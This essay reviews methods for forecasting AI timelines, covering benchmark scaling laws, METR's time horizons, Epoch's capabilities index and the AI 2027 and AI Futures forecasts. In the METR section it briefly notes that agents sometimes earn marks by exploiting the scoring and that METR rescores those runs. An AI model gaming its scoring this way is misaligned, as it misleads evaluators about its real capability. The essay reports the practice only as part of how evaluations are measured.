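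One reader estimated from the published charts that performance that had seemed to need 10^27 FLOP would now need only 10^25. Finnveden doubted this because his extrapolation had already assumed that training text would have to grow faster than it did in those charts, and because the two research groups' losses were not comparable.

In May 2023 he redrew the graphs using the reducible loss from the Hoffmann formula, which lowered the projected compute needed for high scores even before he added any new models. From the new curves, he estimated that an average score of 90% would take about one order of magnitude more compute, and 95% about three. PaLM-2 fell close to the trend, judging by leaked figures for its size and amount of training text.

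OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks he had been using. He used Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 64 times GPT-3's compute. GPT-4 scored above the curve on ARC, a set of school science questions, and close to it on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday events. It scored below the curve on WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to, and on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. On average, its scores were on the trend, or slightly below it after allowing for GPT-4's newer methods and fine-tuning.

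This is a modest success for the method. Scores on the four benchmarks were near the maximum, which left the forecasts little room to be wrong. The new models' losses were also inferred from their size and training data, so their scores are a better test of whether performance rises with scale as expected than of the link between loss and performance.

### Whether models with equal loss get equal scores

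Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, examined that link directly. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. Models with the same loss got the same scores, whatever their size. They found the same with 28 smaller models trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Finnveden's assumption therefore holds well when models have the same training text, tokenization and design.

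The relationship between loss and ability depends most on the training text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models trained on the same data had the same abilities at the same loss, even when they differed in design and in how they divided text into tokens. Models from different companies are not trained on the same data.

To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure loss on a common text, and the choice of text can change the result. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of conversational question answering. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on computer code. On some tasks, a lower loss does not help. *Forecasting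 Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that a model's translations can get worse while its pretraining loss is still falling.

The average loss also doesn't show which tokens a model has become better at predicting. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a small neural network that forecasts test scores from the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were 44% better than those from S-curves based on average loss, so the average seems to leave out a good deal of useful information.

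### Sudden jumps in ability

Three categories in GPT-3's results clearly departed from the smooth trend. On ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models, only the largest model was just beginning to improve. On arithmetic and unscrambling words, scores stayed flat across the smaller models and then rose very quickly. Finnveden thought these two jumps happened because the tasks are narrow, so a model that has found the trick can soon apply it reliably. If so, a broad average would stay smooth even though individual abilities appeared abruptly. He added that scaling could still cause surprises if the tasks that matter most for transformative AI are equally narrow.

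Du and colleagues found jumps on four of their 12 benchmarks. Two were general examinations and two were collections of mathematical word problems. Scores on these four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. That figure applies only to their mixture of English and Chinese text, so it cannot be compared with Chinchilla's loss. A forecaster who had seen only models with losses above 2.2 would have had no trend to extend on these benchmarks.

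Some researchers had argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. Du and colleagues therefore rescored the tests using the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and still found a threshold at the same loss.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three options get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets 0.5. A forecast therefore has to predict the probabilities of particular wrong answers as well as the right one, and these vary a great deal between models.

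They measured the effect with five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test, the probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they measured that probability relative to the other options only, the share fell to 40%, and it fell further when they marked answers as right or wrong. These errors do not cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the answer to one question but not the next.

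Some jumps become predictable when researchers use data from more models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families. Three factors explained about 97% of the variation on standard benchmarks, and a single general factor explained nearly 80%. They used these factors to predict four abilities that other researchers had described as appearing suddenly. They fitted curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones, including some released after they had registered their predictions. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points, calculated from the squared errors they report.

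| Task | Predicted from training compute | Predicted from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

With so many models, the jumps turned into steep but smooth S-curves. Using weaker models, the same method predicted GPT-4's score on AgentBench, a test of models acting as agents, with an error of one or two points.

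The method is less useful for predicting dates, because a future model's other benchmark scores are not available until someone has trained it. A forecaster would have to predict those scores from compute, and model families differ widely in how much they gain from it. Tenfold more compute raised the general factor by 0.52 in Meta's Llama-2 family but by only 0.13 in its older OPT family.

### How far ahead the forecasts have worked

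Average scores over many tasks are easier to forecast than scores on a single task. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used a method much like Finnveden's on models of 36 sizes from 11 designs, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers hid the results of the better models, fitted S-curves to the rest and compared the forecasts with the hidden scores. Forecasts of average scores were off by a mean of 6 percentage points when extrapolating one order of magnitude of compute, and by more over longer distances. For individual tasks, over half of the forecasts were within 10%, but some were far off, especially for multiple-choice tasks.

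Lourie, Hu and Cho were more pessimistic about individual tasks. Of the 46 tasks they examined from an earlier study, only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the others, scores were noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or even fell as the models improved. The two results are compatible, since a forecast can be useful on average and still fail badly on particular tasks. An average is a reasonable guide to timelines if transformative AI requires a broad range of skills, but if one missing ability is holding it up, progress on that ability may be unpredictable.

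Researchers can also skip the loss and predict scores directly from compute. Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the scores on 12 benchmarks with

−log(score) = A / C^α

where C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests the score is first adjusted for guessing. If tenfold more compute halves the left-hand side, for example, a score of 50% rises to 71%, then 84%, then 92%.

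Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times as large. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest, on mathematical word problems, was just under 6. The direct formula had a relative error of about 2%, compared with 6–7% for versions of the two-step method, which predicts the loss and then the score. They think the two-step method does worse because a small error in the predicted loss grows when it is turned into a score, a weakness that Finnveden's forecast shares.

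However, the direct formula holds only for a fixed training recipe. When Krajewski and colleagues trained their models on C4 alone, they could still predict scores on general questions, but performance on code and mathematics fell to the level of guessing. The formula also works only once a model is clearly better than chance, so it cannot predict when an ability will first appear.

All these tests cover much shorter distances than a timeline forecast. Krajewski and colleagues looked less than one order of magnitude ahead, and the 6-point error in Epoch AI's study is for forecasts one order of magnitude ahead. The longest successful forecast they mention is OpenAI's for GPT-4, which predicted performance on a programming test from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. That distance, three orders of magnitude, is the shortest in Finnveden's extrapolation. Nobody has shown that such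 curves hold over five or six orders of magnitude, and developers would change their methods long before scaling that far.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used scores from about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimated the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed. This score followed an S-curve on all six benchmarks. On four of them, a curve fitted to one period also held for the next, with the share of newer models scoring below it within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Most periods lasted only three months, so this is weak evidence that the curves would hold for years.

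In mathematics, the ceiling on scores kept rising at the same pretraining compute. Pretrained models were already close to the ceiling on a test of knowledge but well below it in mathematics and in following instructions, which suggests that much of the gain in those two areas came from post-training. A forecast based only on pretraining loss or compute would leave out that gain and give too late a date for high mathematics scores.

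## The argument from capability trends over time

Forecasters can also extrapolate from tests of finished systems, whose abilities reflect their pretraining, post-training and surrounding software. This method uses neither comparisons with the brain nor training loss. The forecaster measures the capability of each new model, plots the results against release dates, and extends the line to the level that a chosen milestone seems to require. The method does not explain why capability grows, so the forecaster has to assume that the causes of past growth will keep raising it at the same rate.

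### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI's 50% time horizon is how long human experts typically take to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR's summary of the paper, published under the same title (2025), explains that it measured tasks by length because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than with any single step. The time experts needed also strongly predicted whether an AI would succeed.

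METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, and usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three engineers take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically has about four attempts per task. METR has no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

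The AI agent then tries each task six times, and a program marks the results. METR looks for runs in which the agent got its mark by exploiting the scoring, and rescores them. Finally it fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task for a human, and a and b are constants for each AI. The 50% horizon is the length at which p is one half.

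*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), for example, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original tasks. The longer horizon is about 2.5 doublings of the shorter one, and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 between them, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by a little over 40%. If the same rate holds for longer tasks, GPT-5 has a 36% chance of success on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and a 26% chance on eight-hour tasks.

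These percentages are averages over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also isn't the time an agent can work unattended, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Solving a thousand one-hour problems doesn't imply a thousand-hour horizon, because METR counts only coherent tasks that nobody could trivially split among several workers.

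An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do a day of an employee's work. The people METR times have little background on each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR also found exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons varied widely, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

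### From seven months per doubling to less than four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the METR paper, gives GPT-2's horizon as two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's as 50 minutes. The models came out six years apart, in February 2019 and February 2025, so the horizon doubled ten and a half times, or about once every seven months. From this trend, the review estimates that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031.

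METR revised its tasks in January 2026, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). This raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The revision shortened the recent doubling times.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| from 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
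| from 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| from 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both figures in the first row use the same values for them.)

Part of the change comes from the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Lowering the values for old models and raising them for new ones makes the trend line steeper, though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. But growth since 2024 was also much faster than the seven-month trend when measured on the original tasks, so the revision did not create the acceleration.

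The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. On the revised tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of one hour. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's line to several longer tasks, counts a working month as 167 hours, which is log₂ 167, or about 7.4, doublings away. If each doubling takes seven months, AI would reach the working month after 52 months, in June 2029. If each takes four months, it would do so after 30 months, in August 2027.

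The measurements since then have followed the faster line. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. By March she was writing *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is at the top of Cotra's range.

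AI went from one hour to a 40-hour week, or 5.3 doublings, in at most 21 months, which is less than four months per doubling. At seven months per doubling, this would have taken until March 2028. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks again in the meantime, but no plausible effect of the new tasks would account for the sixteen-month difference. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January revision, had already estimated growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of developers' compute. The November figures don't show this slowdown yet.

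Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the two rates give these dates:

| 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| Ten working years | 9.0 | mid-2029 | early 2032 |

Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% makes every projected date later. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is still as wide as it was for GPT-5, the delay is about nine months at the faster rate and seventeen at the slower. METR has found that the two horizons grow at similar rates and expects the same at higher reliability, although testing a 99% horizon would take many more tasks.

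Even the latest date in the table is twenty years before Cotra's 2020 median. The dates conflict with Cotra's forecast only if an AI with one of these time horizons would count as transformative, and METR's measurements don't show whether it would.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, while Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. This is difficult because few models have results on all the same benchmarks, and a benchmark that was hard in 2023 may be too easy to reveal differences between 2026 models. Averaging the percentages would favor models tested on easier benchmarks.

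The index uses item-response theory, a branch of statistics that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores at once:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older benchmark has difficulty 120, a newer one has difficulty 140, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with capability 130 would score 73% on the older benchmark and 27% on the newer. Another model, tested only on the newer benchmark, scores 73%. Its capability must be 150, and it would score about 95% on the older one. Scores from models that took both tests show how much harder the newer one is, so researchers can place models on one scale even when they have no test in common.

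Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Those models came out fourteen months apart, so the gain between them was roughly 17 points a year. Late in 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate of about 8. The change came around the time developers began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

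A trend line can bend by chance, especially when the forecaster picks the date of the bend after seeing the data. Epoch AI tested for acceleration again in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* and found it on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models have to solve without external tools, possibly because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of work. But the WeirdML results covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

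Reinforcement learning works best where programs can check the answers, so Epoch AI cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much outside these two subjects. METR's November update partly supports this caution. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast of when programming will be automated can therefore reasonably use the faster rate, but a forecast of when AI will do all of science needs a further assumption about work that is hard to check.

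The index also lacks a threshold. Nobody knows what score a transformative model would get, and the scale gives no basis for guessing, whereas a forecaster can at least imagine a task that takes a year. People have mostly used the index to measure how fast AI is progressing and have taken the threshold from elsewhere.

### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all programming at an AI company early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their medians were somewhat later. One of the forecasts behind the scenario extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon and allowed each doubling to take less time than the one before.

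The case for an upward bend in the trend is mainly conceptual. If AI will one day complete tasks of every length at least as reliably as human experts, its horizon will be infinite, but a horizon that doubles at a steady rate would never become infinite. The skills for managing a long project may also be general. A worker who can plan and correct mistakes over one year probably needs few new abilities to do so over two, while going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks might require learning to use a new tool.

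The forecast date depends heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, which is 12.2 doublings short of a threshold of one working year. If each doubling takes four months, AI reaches that threshold in September 2029. If the first takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, AI reaches it in January 2028.

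In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. One of its main criticisms was that a curve of this shape reaches infinity after a fixed time, almost regardless of where it starts. In the example above, the doubling times of 4, 3.6, 3.24... months never add up to more than 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by December 2028. If GPT-5's horizon had been 25 seconds instead of 25 minutes, sixty times shorter, the bent curve would have reached a working year only five months later, compared with two years later for the straight line. The bent curve's forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed rate of shortening and hardly at all on today's measurements. titotal also argued that the historical data gave little support to the curve.

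Lifland, who had worked on the forecast, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but continued to defend an upward bend on the conceptual grounds. That defence is reasonable but limited, because an infinite horizon at some point does not determine when the curve starts to bend or how sharply. A curve that stays straight until 2035 is equally consistent with the argument.

Early data fell below the scenario's curve. A commenter on tdo's post observed that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes in August. The longest 50% horizon METR had measured by the start of 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. If the ratio between its two horizons was the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was about one hour, a quarter of what the curve required.

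In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had gone at about 65% of the pace implied by the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions. At that pace, the scenario's transition from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They raised the figure to about 75% after seeing data up to July 2026. The scenario was still much closer than a forecast of gradual progress towards 2050 would have been, at least on the benchmarks it covered.

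### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model combines the time horizon with the approach of Cotra and Davidson. The forecaster chooses the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need and how much the trend bends upwards before reaching it. The model uses these inputs to calculate the effective compute required. It then simulates the growth of effective compute, including AI's contribution to research, as Davidson's model does. The time horizon therefore depends on the date only through the growth of effective compute.

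Each of these inputs can change the forecast date. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, mainly because of METR's revised tasks and new models' results. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

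On a straight line with four-month doublings, cutting the threshold from three years to one moves the forecast date about six months earlier. On the bent curve in the example above, it moves the date less than two months earlier. Shortening the doubling time has a larger effect. Over 12.2 doublings on a straight line, going from 5.5 months to 4 moves the date a year and a half earlier. This helps forecasters, because METR can measure the doubling time but nobody can measure the threshold.

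The medians have moved earlier with every update.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone in the last row is harder to reach because it requires AI to replace a company's researchers as well as its programmers. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%.

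By August, Lifland and colleagues had become unhappy with using time horizons to set the requirement. They conceded that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people disagree strongly about the trend's upward bend, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. This measure is closer to the milestone than a test score is, but estimates of it rely partly on employees' reports of their own productivity.

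The November forecast depends heavily on one piece of evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of such a large effect by then had been less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues responded by discarding the simulated futures that did not match the evidence and by trying several simpler extrapolations.

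| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up of software research for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
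| Growth in the speed-up that employees report | mid-2028 |

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use information from or about Anthropic. Several also use the same assessment, so an error in it would shift their dates together. The model's February date also depends on what else the forecasters require the model to match. When they required the effect to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the dates became later, because AI's contribution was then growing more slowly than in the typical simulation. All the dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

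The two records appear to conflict. AI had progressed at about three quarters of the pace in *AI 2027* on numerical measures, yet Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true if AI speeds up research more at a given level of measured capability than the scenario assumed. In that case, the thresholds in the earlier models were too high. Another possible explanation is that the estimate of 1.7 is too high. The forecasters describe their analysis of where the model went wrong as highly preliminary.

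### What counts as an equal step

All these extrapolations assume that equal distances on the scale represent equal amounts of progress. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 120. If the upper part of the scale were stretched so that the last score became 130, the models would keep the same order, but steady progress would look like acceleration. Test results show directly which of two models is better, but saying by how much requires an assumption.

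The capabilities index assumes an S-curve relating capability to the score on each benchmark. This restricts the scale a good deal, since a stretched scale would usually fit the scores worse. The remaining freedom in the scale can still affect the measured trend, as METR found with a similar index when it studied Anthropic's models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the annual gain rose from about 15 points to about 29 after October 2025, a ratio of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

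Time horizons use a familiar unit, hours of human work, but that unit may not measure difficulty for an AI evenly. In METR's formula, difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of task length. Nguyen and Fithian tested this straight-line relationship on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by replacing it with a flexible curve shared by all the systems. The curve predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. It is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

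This weakens comparisons that include GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes. Its successors could lengthen their horizons about sevenfold with little real improvement, which would make growth after 2023 look faster than it was. The flat stretch cannot explain the later growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it at one hour, and the doubling time since then has been under four months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. Their result does show that the line relating task length to difficulty can have kinks, and nobody knows whether there is another one between a working week and a working year. The forecast dates would move earlier if the line were flat there and later if it were steep.

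METR defends the exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. METR rejected a logistic curve, which would level off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing, so small changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling enormously. These are good reasons to prefer the exponential over the measured range. The hyperbola's worse fit also counts against assuming a strong upward bend, at least up to March 2025.

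### Few long tasks, and fewer that people have timed

To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that the AI can do and tasks that it can't. As Understanding AI explained in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of METR's hardest problems, which left few tasks to show the upper limit of its ability. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from about 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. In May, METR added a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

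The longer tasks in the November update ease this problem but bring back an older one, the reliance on estimated task lengths. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, METR had timed people on only five and had estimated the rest. Timing four engineers on a month-long task would take four months of paid work for one data point, and some of the engineers would fail. METR's newest tasks therefore have estimated lengths too, and the top of the trend depends on how well experts can guess how long a job would take.

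Such errors may affect the trend less than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for few human attempts, failed attempts and guessed times. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28–47%, since a task that many experts fail is harder than it looks from the successful attempts alone. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. At the current pace, a shift by a factor of 2.3 changes the date when any threshold is reached by a little over four months.

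An error that grows with task length would be worse because it would change the slope. For example, METR might have put its strongest engineers on the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and asked METR for it. Experts would cause a similar error if they systematically underestimated the time long projects take, as people often do. The true horizons of the newest models would then be longer than the published ones.

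Even an accurate horizon on METR's tasks can be the wrong quantity to compare with a threshold such as automating a company's research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that 80% horizons extrapolated from the capabilities index were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the horizon on real work grows as fast as the one on METR's tasks, doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of a year and a half. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026. If that continues, the delay will keep increasing.

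### Length and rare knowledge

Longer tasks also tend to require rarer knowledge. Almost anyone can look up a fact in a few minutes, but a task that takes a skilled engineer a week is likely to involve a specialised tool or a technique that few people know. An AI with a longer time horizon may therefore have become better at sustained work, or it may have acquired more rare knowledge, and METR's scores do not separate the two.

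If knowledge and persistence together have produced a steady trend on software tasks, a forecaster can extrapolate it without knowing how much each contributed, as long as longer tasks require them in similar proportions. The split matters more when the forecaster extends the trend to other kinds of work. AI has learned a great deal about programming from public code and from practice on problems that can be graded automatically. Much of what an experienced biologist or manager knows cannot be learned from either source, so an AI that had gained its long horizon mainly through knowledge of software would start from a much shorter one in those fields.

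This distinction also affects the argument for an upward bend, which assumes that an AI able to manage a one-year project has most of what it needs for a ten-year project. That is plausible if persistence is the main obstacle. But if longer tasks require knowledge that fewer people have and fewer texts contain, each doubling requires something new, and the only reason for doublings to get shorter is that AI is speeding up the research. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was mid-2028, more than a year before the straight line from GPT-5 reaches tasks that take a working year. Someone who accepts METR's data but doubts both the bend and the speed-up would be left with the straight line's date, near the end of 2029.

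## The case for longer timelines: test scores and whole jobs

If METR's trend continues, by about 2029 AI will complete software tasks that take a person a working year. Some forecasters accept that and still expect AI to need decades to transform the economy. They agree that training loss is falling and test scores are rising, but think neither measures what it takes to do a whole job.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it within ten. That median is slightly earlier than Cotra's original one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), stressed a single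 missing ability, learning on the job. None of them thinks AI will be unimportant.

### An early exchange about benchmarks

A researcher in natural language processing made much of this case in 2020, when commenting on Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT-3's scores. The researcher doubted that even near-perfect scores would reveal much about automation. A model might write an article that looks like a journalist's, but the journalist also has to decide what is news, persuade people to talk, judge which of them to trust and take responsibility for the result. Nobody knew how to turn all of that into a test with inputs and correct outputs.

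The researcher also pointed to the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences that people had labelled with their grammatical structure. Models eventually made fewer errors on it than the human labellers, but did not gain the understanding of language that its creators had hoped would follow. Reaching "human level" on such a test can also be easy. When a question lacks context, people disagree about the answer, and a model can match them with plausible guesses.

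Finnveden agreed that a successor to GPT-3 with a million times the compute could not do the work of a journalist, manager or programmer. But he thought that solving dozens of benchmarks in 2022 instead of 2032 would still be evidence of faster progress. The researcher also thought that to automate a job, a business would have to work out in advance what it wanted in every situation, and that ordinary software could often do the job after that. Finnveden replied that machine learning needs only people who can recognise a good result, even if they can't describe how to produce one.

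Finnveden was right about this. Reinforcement learning rewards good results without specifying the steps, and it has taken AI furthest in programming, one of the jobs on the researcher's list. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes a similar mistake by Frey and Osborne, who predicted in 2013 that computerisation would depend on programmers planning explicitly for every contingency. The researcher's doubts about benchmarks have proved more accurate.

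### Short, clean and easy to check

People who build benchmarks tend to choose tasks that are easy to explain and mark. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, although lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. If developers train their models on similar tasks, scores can rise faster than the models' usefulness.

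Some newer benchmarks use realistic work, but their results vary widely. In February, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared three of them.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Freelance projects, mostly design and multimedia |
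| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Who marks it | Human experts | An AI with a list of criteria | Human evaluators |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Someone could have concluded from GDPval alone that AI was about to replace office workers, or from the Remote Labor Index alone that it was nearly useless to them. All three benchmarks also leave out much of an ordinary job. The AI gets its instructions once, can't ask the client questions, and doesn't need to know anything about a company's policies or plans. Brand and Burnham therefore expected that even AI with very high scores would change how people work without replacing them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time delegating and checking.

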